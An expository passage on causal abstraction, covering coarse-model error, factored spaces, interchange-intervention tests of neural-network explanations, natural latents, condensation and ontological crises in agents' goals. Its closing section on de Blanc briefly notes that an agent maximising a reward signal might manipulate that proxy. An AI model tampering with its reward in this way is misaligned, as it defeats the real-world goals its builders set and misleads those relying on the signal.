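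In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the fine model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500, and no intervention on the pixels can fix one count while leaving the other entirely free. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) similarly say it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

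Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common case in practice. This is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of fine variables. The energy model isn't a constructive abstraction, because both energies depend on mass.

### How wrong is a coarse model?

Few coarse models in science pass any of these tests exactly. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the answers the two routes give. In the basic version, a coarse model's error is the largest such distance across all allowed interventions and settings of the exogenous variables. A model with zero error is a τ-abstraction. The modeller chooses how to measure distance, because a researcher may care about mistakes in some variables but not others.

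If the exogenous variables have probabilities, one can average the error over them instead. Suppose the route map's time for the ramp is off by 2 seconds for ordinary loads and by 60 seconds for tall racks, which make up one trip in a hundred. The worst-case error is 60 seconds, and the average is about 2.6. The average is the better guide for planning an afternoon of deliveries, but it is little help in judging the danger to a rack of paint. A third measure is the probability that the error reaches some threshold, which here is 1 per cent for a threshold of 30 seconds.

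A comparison that averages over the exogenous variables still depends on the worst intervention. For example, one way to "set the room to 70°F" in the fine model is to make one corner scorching and freeze the rest of the room, which a heater is unlikely to do. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a probability distribution over the ways people might carry out a coarse intervention, so that unlikely ones count for little.

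The claim "raising total cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease" can have a small average error if 95 per cent of the diets that raise the total do so through LDL. But if doctors switch to diets that raise HDL, the same claim becomes badly wrong, although nothing about the human body has changed. A coarse causal claim like this one includes an assumption about which interventions people will use.

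A coarse model can have little error and still not be worth using. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, compare two simplifications of a lung cancer model. One keeps variables for smoking and a health index, and has an error of about 0.385. The other keeps a single variable and has zero error because it contains no causal effects. Zennaro and colleagues therefore also measure how much information is lost when they translate a problem into the coarse model, solve it there and translate the answer back. A coarse state can correspond to many fine states, so their method spreads probability evenly over them when translating back. They concede that this may make no physical sense for interventions.

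All these definitions assume that somebody already has both models. Xia and Bareinboim object that in practice nobody has either, only limited data about the fine variables. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, try to learn the map between levels from observations alone, with some prior knowledge of which fine variables belong to which coarse one. The best fit is not unique. In the linear case they study, a map and its negative fit equally well, and only the true map is guaranteed to be right about interventions. (The next section covers tests of a claimed match on neural networks and simulated systems.)

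### Both levels in one model

So far, the fine and coarse variables have been in separate models. An agent may want them in the same model, for example to learn about both the temperature and the molecules from a thermometer reading. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) argue in *Factored Space Models* that causal graphs, the usual tool, are unsuited to this.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. We can use a rule called d-separation to read from the graph which variables are independent of each other, given what is already known. Ideally, the graph shows all the independences that hold and no others.

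Now flip two coins and let *S* be the number of heads. A careless clerk flips a third coin and reports *R*, which is *S* if that coin lands tails and *S* + 1 if it lands heads. Three things are true:

- Once we know *S*, learning how the two coins landed reveals nothing more about *R*.
- Once we know how the two coins landed, learning *S* reveals nothing more about *R*, because we could already work it out.
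- *R* is not independent of the coins and *S* taken together.

No graph with nodes for the pair of coins, *S* and *R* can represent all three. Under d-separation, the first two would imply that *R* is independent of both the coins and *S*, which contradicts the third. The natural graph, with arrows from the coins to *S* and from *S* to *R*, does not represent the second. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same argument for a list of quantities, their average and a noisy effect of that average. The problem arises because the fine variables completely determine the coarse one.

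A factored space starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors, instead of a list of variables. The possible worlds are all combinations of the factors' values. Just the first two coins give two factors and four worlds: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 1 is heads. Any function of the world counts as a variable, so *S* is a variable just as the coins are.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The first coin's history is {1}, the second's is {2}, and the history of *S* is {1, 2}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. The two coins are structurally independent, but neither is structurally independent of *S*.

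Conditioning on a variable can make factors dependent on each other. If *S* = 1, the remaining worlds are 01 and 10. Each coin then determines the other, so by definition each coin's history contains both factors. If *S* is 0 or 2, only one world remains, so both histories are empty. Structural independence given *S* requires the two histories to be disjoint for every value of *S*, so the coins are not structurally independent given their sum.

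The main theorem connects these histories to probability. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it under every distribution that keeps the factors independent. Requiring this for every such distribution rules out coincidences. For example, with two fair coins, whether the coins match is statistically independent of how the first one lands. But if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a match is slightly more likely when the first shows heads. The first coin and the match are not structurally independent, because they share a factor.

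The clerk's coin adds a third factor. Given *S*, the history of *R* is {3}, while the history of the pair of coins is either {1, 2} or empty, so the two histories don't overlap. Given the pair, the history of *S* is empty. Without conditioning, the history of *R* is {1, 2, 3}, which overlaps with the histories of the coins and *S*. All three facts therefore hold in one model.

Garrabrant and colleagues also use histories to define an order in time, in which one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Each coin comes before *S*, but the pair of coins has the same history as *S*, so neither the pair nor *S* comes before the other. This fits the idea that a coarse state is a less detailed description of the complete fine state, not a later effect of it.

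The theorem applies to finite spaces and concerns independence, so it doesn't replace the two-route test for interventions. The choice of factors also matters, because any distribution has a trivial factored space with a single factor, in which no two non-constant variables are structurally independent.

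## How can a claimed match between levels be tested?

Fully checking that a coarse model agrees with a fine one would require trying every allowed intervention on both. Researchers can't do that for a large system, so they test a sample of them. Much of this work concerns neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through successive layers of numbers. A researcher can read and overwrite every number in a network, which is impossible with a brain or a warehouse. The network is the fine model, and the coarse model is usually a short algorithm that might explain what the network does.

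### Swapping part of a computation

Suppose a network adds three numbers. Someone claims that it adds the first two and then adds the third, and that a particular part of its hidden state (the numbers in a layer between input and output) holds the first sum. To test this, we run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and record that part of the hidden state. Then we run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite the same part with the recorded values. If the claim is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12.

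We would expect an output of 6 if that part of the hidden state made no difference, 9 if it held only the first number, and 15 if it held the total. But a single swap is weak evidence, because the output would also be 12 if that part held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 11 = 12). Recording from a run on 4 + 5 + 7 instead would separate the two claims. The output would still be 12 if the recorded part held the sum of the first two numbers, but would be 13 if it held the sum of the last two.

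A swap like this is called an interchange intervention. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define it as fixing variables to the values they would take on a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the corresponding swap. If the outputs match in 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 90 per cent.

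A perfect score still leaves a lot unchecked. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that the measure compares only final outputs, so a variable in the middle of the computation can be wrong without lowering the score. Suppose the claim also says that a later layer holds the total, which should be 12 after the swap. If that layer still held 6 and the network reached 12 by another path, a researcher who swapped only the first sum wouldn't notice. The swaps also use only values that arise on real inputs, and are made only in parts of the network that the claim mentions.

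Finding the right part to swap is difficult because trained networks tend to spread a quantity over many numbers. Suppose the adder's hidden state has two numbers, *u* = *S* + *c* and *v* = *S* − *c*, where *S* is the sum of the first two inputs and *c* is the third input, and the network outputs *u*. On 1 + 2 + 3, *u* is 6 and *v* is 0. On 4 + 5 + 6, *u* is 15 and *v* is 3. If we replace *S* in the first run with *S* from the second, the claim predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping *u* gives 15 and swapping *v* gives 6, so neither test supports the claim. But *S* is half of *u* + *v*, and *c* is half of *u* − *v*. If we convert the hidden state to *S* and *c*, swap *S*, and convert back, *u* becomes 12, as the claim predicts.

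The conversion is called an alignment map, and it has to be invertible so that we can convert back. In the adder it is linear, so it only scales and adds the original numbers. Researchers usually find the map by distributed alignment search. They choose in advance which converted numbers will stand for each variable of the algorithm. They then train the map until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, which means the map is fitted to the same claim it is used to test.

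### A map that fits anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that some map will then match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
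- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable in practice. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, they prove that the second condition holds with probability one when the weights are random and have unlimited precision.

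The proof relies on the fact that a single real number has enough digits to encode a whole input, so the map can store a code for the entire input in every converted number. In the adder, the "first sum" swapped in from the other run would contain a code for 4, 5, 6, while the rest of the state would contain a code for 1, 2, 3. The network never produces that mixture by itself, so the map can convert it back into any unused hidden state, including one that makes the network output 12. The map can give the right answer for every possible swap in this way, however the network actually adds. Another map would make the same network fit the claim that it adds the last two numbers first.

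An existence proof doesn't show that anybody could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if the items are identical within both pairs or within neither. The network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The candidate algorithm checks whether the items in each pair are identical, then compares the two results. With linear maps, the match between network and algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find in the earlier layers. With more flexible, non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the choice of map. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

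An algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the answer in one step failed the test, scoring about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, because the first item seems to be recoverable from the hidden state.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model has to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the answer is Ann. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet the non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smaller trained models, which cannot do the task. These cases fall outside the theorem,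 which assumes a network that solves the task. An untrained model has no procedure for finding Ann, so the map must be supplying that procedure.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and a different group of co-authors found small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues say nobody has found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the scores of linear maps improved roughly as the model got better at the task, while a large non-linear map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. This makes the linear maps look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they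 may be learning part of the task too.

### Control, representation and prediction

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that if almost any mapping between physical states and program states counts, a physical object runs far too many programs. One response was to require that the object's parts also have the right causal relations. The new theorem shows that this requirement is not enough when the mapping is unrestricted.

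Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to say that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense. Anyone who has the map can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and can change one variable while leaving the others alone. If explaining a system means knowing how to manipulate it, they argue, the map is enough. This is true, but for the maps in the proof, the control comes from a table already filled in with the algorithm's answers. Such a map gives no reason to think that the network would compute the first sum without intervention.

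They also argue that the maps are hard to find, and report that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is consistent with the result for the algorithm that copies the first item, but not with the scores of 100 per cent on untrained language models, where the maps were also multi-layered reversible networks.

Their treatment of representation gives a better reason to be selective about maps. On the account they use, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose the adder outputs 11 for 2 + 2 + 6. The algorithm "add the first two numbers, except that 2 + 2 is 5" fits the network perfectly, and under it the output is correct. To say that the network misrepresented the first sum as 5, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse.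 Perfect agreement under swaps therefore can't be the only standard.

A claimed match between levels can also be tested by whether it predicts behavior in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should succeed with arrows as well. Similarly, a map between levels is better supported if it still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how well a model would do on variants of a task.

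This answers much of the objection, and some of the evidence comes from Sutter and colleagues themselves. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, so a test on new names would have revealed the map's flaw. However, maps trained by the same method did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The reply also gives no general rule for choosing acceptable maps in advance. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary between tasks and kinds of system.

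### Deliberately broken explanations

A test is hard to judge without cases where the right answer is known. Méloux and colleagues therefore built ten simulated systems, each with a coarse explanation that experts accept. One pairs gas particles with a gas law, and another pairs individual predators and prey with equations for their populations. The rest include heat flow, a gene network, electronic circuits, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor (also discussed in the section on Marr's three levels). The researchers then made invalid versions by altering a model, the map between levels, or the conditions under which the explanation holds.

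They ran over thirty metrics on these cases. Some compare outputs under ordinary conditions, and others compare how strongly each input affects the output. A third group measures information, for example by testing whether the coarse variables can be decoded from the fine state. Causal metrics compare the two models after interventions on both. The metrics based on causal abstraction best separated valid from invalid explanations and could be applied to every system. Several of the others gave valid explanations high error scores.

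Six further experiments tested the metrics on failures that either leave ordinary behaviour unchanged or appear only under particular interventions. No metric from the non-causal families detected them consistently, and interchange intervention accuracy detected two. Only the Causal Abstraction Error, which Méloux and colleagues propose, detected all six.

Two of the failures involved fine variables that the coarse model leaves out. Leaving out a variable amounts to claiming that it has no effect on what the coarse model predicts, and a test that never changes the variable can't check that claim. If the robot compared its route map, which ignores the load, with its simulator, and the only loads it simulated were boxes of gloves, the two would agree about the ramp until the test included a tall rack of paint.

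The Causal Abstraction Error includes changes of this kind. In its top-down version, the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose some coarse variables at random, and a random value for each.
2. Choose a fine state that the coarse-graining map assigns to those values, and set the fine variables accordingly.
3. In some trials, also scramble the fine variables that the coarse model leaves out. Change nothing in the coarse model to match.
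4. Run both models, translate the fine result into coarse terms, and measure how far apart the two results are.
5. Repeat, and take the average.

In symbols, with *i* for the fine intervention, ω(*i*) for its coarse counterpart, *u* for the fine model's exogenous variables and *D* for the measure of distance,

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i,u}\Big[D\big(Y_{\text{coarse}}^{\,do(\omega(i))},\; \tau(Y_{\text{fine}}^{\,do(i)}(u))\big)\Big].$$

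The test scrambles the variables that the coarse model omits. The coarse model has no matching change, so any effect of the scrambling on the translated result adds to the error. Without this step, the metric missed both failures that involved omitted variables.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from an invalid one almost every time. Rarer errors take more interventions to detect, on the order of 1/*p* for an error that affects a fraction *p* of cases, however large the network is. In one experiment, a transformer ranked the items in a list, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. Detecting the error took about 2.5 interventions per item in the list.

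Scrambling can also make a valid explanation look worse than it is. In one of the six experiments, it sometimes put the fine model into states it would never otherwise reach. This raised the valid explanation's error and made the invalid one harder to identify.

The perfect record deserves some caution because the same researchers designed both the metric and the failures it had to detect. They also built every alignment map by hand, for systems chosen because they have clean coarse descriptions. The benchmark therefore shows how well a metric evaluates a given map, but finding a map is much harder than evaluating one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. Their metric makes this harder by allowing only constructive abstractions, but it doesn't solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised.

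### Testing a model from the inside

The warehouse robot could use many of these methods to check its route map against its simulator. It could pick junctions and blocked aisles at random, choose matching starting states, vary the load, and compare travel times. At 8 seconds a run, 30 runs would take four minutes and could be done while the robot charges. If only one trip in a hundred involves a tall rack, the robot would need about 300 random runs, or 40 minutes, to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Choosing tall racks on purpose would be quicker, if there were already reason to suspect that height matters. The loads should stay realistic, because testing with a ten-tonne rack would make the route map seem less accurate than it is in normal use.

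The robot can't run the same test on the warehouse itself, because it can't put the building back exactly as it was and change one thing, and it doesn't control most of what it would like to vary. The test therefore shows only that the route map agrees with the simulator, which may itself be wrong. If the simulator's figure for slipperiness is out of date, a route map adjusted to match will be wrong in the same way. The robot also can't scramble something that the simulator leaves out, such as the worker who collects the pallets.

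The robot also has to find its own coarse-graining map, with no agreed explanation to check it against. If it keeps redrawing its junctions until the two models agree, it may get a map that fits only the runs it has already tried. It would do better to choose the junctions first and then test them with loads and aisles it didn't use to choose them.

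## Can models built from different concepts be translated into each other?

The tests in the last section start from a proposed map between two models, but there may be no such map if the models use different latent variables.

Suppose two warehouse robots work on the same floor, and each has a sensor on its left wheel and another on its right. On every trip each sensor reports whether its wheel slipped. Each wheel slips half the time, and the two reports match on 82 per cent of trips. One robot explains this with a floor that is wet or dry with equal probability, and wheels that slip independently with probability 0.9 when it is wet and 0.1 when it is dry. The other robot's model has three kinds of floor:

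- soaked, on 32 per cent of trips, when both wheels always slip;
- dry, on 32 per cent, when neither slips;
- damp, on 36 per cent, when each wheel slips half the time, independently of the other.

The two models give the same probabilities for wheel slips, with 0.41 for both wheels slipping, 0.41 for neither, and 0.09 for each wheel slipping alone. If the floor changes at random between trips, data from any number of trips will fit both models equally well. But "wet" can't be translated into the other robot's terms, because it has a probability of 0.5 and no combination of soaked, damp and dry adds up to that.

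Translating between models can be difficult because models with identical testable predictions can have very different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising this point. In statistics, *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) sets out three frameworks for explaining the same associations between variables, one of which uses a latent common cause. Yet people usually understand each other. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables will translate into another's.

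### Entropy

Their answer uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has about 0.47. Entropy also limits how far data can be compressed. Abram Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) gives the example of a weather diary in a place where half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy. If we write 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, a day takes 1.5 digits on average. That equals the entropy, and Claude Shannon proved that no code can use fewer on average.

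The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains about *Y* once we know *X*. It is zero when *X* determines *Y*.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They define two properties that a latent variable can have:

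- Mediation: once we know the latent, the observations are independent of each other. If we roll a die of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates between the rolls.
- Redundancy: each observation determines the latent by itself. We can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of it.

A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. If two parts of the gas are far apart and each has a great many molecules, we can work out the temperature from either part. Once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one part give us almost no further information about those in the other.

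The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, meaning that they are independent once Λ is known, and suppose we can read Λ′ from either of them. If two values of Λ′ were still possible after we learned Λ, *X*₁ could give one value while *X*₂ gave the other. But they always give the same value, so only one value of Λ′ is possible once we know Λ.

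If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the observations. Bob's latent is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever concepts he uses. If his latent is natural too, each determines the other.

No condition weaker than redundancy would be enough. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once we know *X*₁, it has no remaining uncertainty that could be correlated with *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also have used *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ as well, and redundancy means that it is a function of each.

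In the robots' case, "wet or dry" mediates between the wheels but isn't redundant, because a slip on the left wheel leaves a 10 per cent chance that the floor is dry, or 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If each sensor reports a thousand times while the floor stays the same, either log alone is enough to tell almost certainly whether the floor is wet, so "wet or dry" is very nearly a natural latent. The three-state model also no longer fits the data, because it predicts slip rates of 100, 50 or 0 per cent, and the logs show about 90 or 10.

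### Coins and medians

Real cases are approximate, so the theorem comes with an error bound. For two observations,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the first error measures how far the observations are from independent given Λ, and the second is the uncertainty about Λ′ that a single observation can leave.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and computes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two medians nearly always match, but the second batch still leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

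A rough calculation explains that number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The bias is within 0.03 of one half with probability 0.06, and in that case the median is close to a fair coin toss and carries about 1 bit. This gives about 0.06 bits overall. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits.

Almost all of the error comes from coins that are close to fair, where the median could take either value. Similarly, two parts of a gas give very close but not identical estimates of its temperature, so the rounded estimates can differ in the last digit when the true temperature is near a rounding boundary.

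### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they see into separate observations. The choice matters because a coin's bias can be estimated much better from a thousand flips than from one. As Demski describes it, the theory starts from the assumption that the agents already share a few variables, and is an attempt to show that their world models will therefore correspond more widely.

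Many divisions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact can be read with certainty from each observation alone, and the observations are independent once we know that fact. The single-trip wheel reports have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of reports occur, so no fact can be read with certainty from each report alone, but the reports are still correlated.

Wentworth and Lorell also studied a looser kind of natural latent, where each of the three variables (the latent and the two observations) only has to mediate between the other two. They hoped to prove that wherever a loose one exists approximately, a strict one does too. Their first proof had a fatal flaw, according to the web introduction to *Natural Latents*. In August 2026 they posted a new proof in a "Redux" of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post that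 had announced the first proof.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions matters, because even a small difference in their predictions can make their natural latents very different. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, describes a channel that takes in a million random bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output is a copy of the input, and Bob is nearly certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, the chance of fifty fair coins all landing heads, so about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty.

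Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. One argued that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers think about a whole system. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for each hypothesis instead of deriving one set from the mixture. That seems right for Alice and Bob, who both know the two hypotheses, but it gives no general rule for spotting such cases. Wentworth and Lorell later found a bound for latents built in one particular way, but they call it mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* adds that a latent that is natural over a mixture of distributions in a sufficiently robust way is also natural over each distribution separately.

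Concepts can also match because of how the models learn, which this theory does not cover. Ziyin and Chuang study embedded deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. Most of the best solutions for two such networks do not share a representation, but ordinary training leads both networks to the same one, up to a rotation, even when their sizes and training data differ.

### Condensation

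A natural latent is one variable shared by all the observations, but shared information often comes in layers. Suppose a warehouse has two halls, each hall has two shelves, and each shelf holds two boxes. Each box has a label that gives its supplier, product and colour, each coded as 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the boxes in a hall have the same supplier, all the boxes on a shelf have the same product, and the colour varies from box to box. The shelves are clusters, and the halls are groups of clusters.

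Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with arrangements like this. It allows one latent variable for every subset of the observations, though most can be empty. Here the supplier is the latent for the four boxes in a hall, the product is the latent for the two on a shelf, and the colour is the latent for a single box. Together, the latents attached to a box must be enough to reconstruct its label.

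Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the cost is the total amount of text fetched. For a set *A* of observations, the conditioned score is

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_B \mid \Lambda_{\text{above } B}),$$

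where Λ_B is the latent for subset *B*, and the latents above it belong to larger subsets that contain *B*. Conditioning on them reflects the fact that the clerk always fetches them too. If each supplier ships mostly one product, for example, the shelf's notebook can be shorter because the clerk already has the supplier's name.

The score can never be lower than the entropy of the labels requested. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible request. The costs in bits for three ways of storing the labels are:

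| Request | Minimum | Each label stored separately | Everything in one notebook | Sorted by hall, shelf and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Two boxes on one shelf | 4 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Two boxes on different shelves in one hall | 5 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| All eight boxes | 14 | 24 | 14 | 14 |

The single notebook compresses all eight labels as much as possible, but it is a poor way to look up one box. Only the sorted arrangement does as well as possible on every request.

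Eisenstat's agreement theorem covers any two perfect condensations of the same observations. Each subset's latent in one condensation, together with all the latents above it, determines the corresponding latents in the other. Individual latents need not match. For example, another robot might record whether the product's digit equals the supplier's instead of recording the product itself. That record alone gives no information about the product, but the record and the supplier together determine it. An approximate version of the theorem limits the remaining uncertainty when the scores are nearly perfect.

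Theorems from 2026 connect condensation to natural latents. Anyone who has a natural latent can build a condensation, with at most twice the error, by assigning the latent to the full set of observations and storing each observation separately below it. A condensation yields a natural latent for a set of observations only when no smaller group within the set shares much extra information of its own. For example, suppose boxes 1 and 2 come from one shelf and box 3 comes from the other shelf in the same hall. The supplier and the first shelf's product together mediate between all three labels, and any two of the boxes are enough to recover both facts. But box 3 alone doesn't reveal the first shelf's product, so the three boxes have no natural latent, even though the condensation describes them perfectly.

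### Doubts about condensation

Demski warns that some data have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. One example is two coins and a lamp that lights when they match. Any two of the three determine the third, so 2 bits describe them all, but no two share any information. Every way of storing them requires reading more bits than the minimum for some request.

Demski also thinks the theory is a poor model of thinking, because it ignores how much computation is needed and its rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. A reader of his review asked whether the best arrangement would be one notebook per question. Demski replied that the best arrangement usually recovers meaningful latents. The box example supports him, since separate storage wastes bits whenever a request covers two boxes on one shelf. But this waste occurs only if visitors ask several questions at once, which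 is one of the assumptions he finds hard to justify.

Another reader worried that different kinds of AI system might have no data structures in common, and that mathematical frameworks like this one tend to be too general to be informative. Demski answered that the theorem is some evidence of common structure, because it proves agreement under certain conditions. It is still unclear how often those conditions hold. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives an example where they do, which he calls somewhat artificial. Each observation in it is the sum of rolls of a few dice with unknown biases. Visual scenes are harder. We can infer the rough shape of a tree from scattered points, but if a branch is nearly as large as the tree, we can't infer the tree's shape without looking at the branch, which makes the latents for the tree and the branch difficult to separate.

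He also considers a random walk, where two models may divide the path at different points. The latents in one model may then have no exact counterparts in the other, but a few latents in one can together nearly determine each latent in the other. An agent could still use such a translation, though it would no longer match latents one to one.

Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) tries the score on small language models. He compares sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active, with principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most. Sparse autoencoders scored better on the openings of children's stories. When the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, principal component analysis won, because a few broad distinctions narrow down 50 options better than a few features that each pick out one word. Kirchner says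 he hasn't tested whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters for translation. (Whether shared concepts would be real patterns in the world is a matter for a later section.)

### Goals stated in an old model's terms

An agent also has to translate when it replaces its own model, because its goals may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it is no longer obvious which states it should prefer.

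One way to avoid the problem is to define goals by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He proposes to translate the utility function, which assigns a number to each state according to how desirable it is. His models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A map φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a map ψ goes the other way. De Blanc looks for the pair of maps that minimises

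$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and *D* measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The first term is small if we can predict an action's result in the new model by translating to the old model, predicting there, and translating back. The second is small if the old model, reached through φ, gives the right sensor readings. The other two terms make the same checks in reverse. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

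De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the best of ten runs matched the cells as follows:

| New cell | Old cell |
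|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the original goal had been to stand in cell 3, the same map would give new cell 4 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of about 0.5. Counting from the left would have favoured new cell 3, and the original goal doesn't determine which choice is right.

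De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't handle continuous models, new sensors or time steps of different lengths. It also compares only the models' structure and predictions, which may not be enough to determine what a goal refers to. Suppose a sealed crate holds either paint or varnish, and nothing the robot can see or do depends on which one it holds. Swapping the two in the map between models leaves de Blanc's measure unchanged, even if the robot's goal is to deliver paint.

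*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests defining goals through descriptions that pick out the relevant objects in whatever model the agent learns. The designer then has to make assumptions about the environment in advance, such as that it will contain objects that fit the description.

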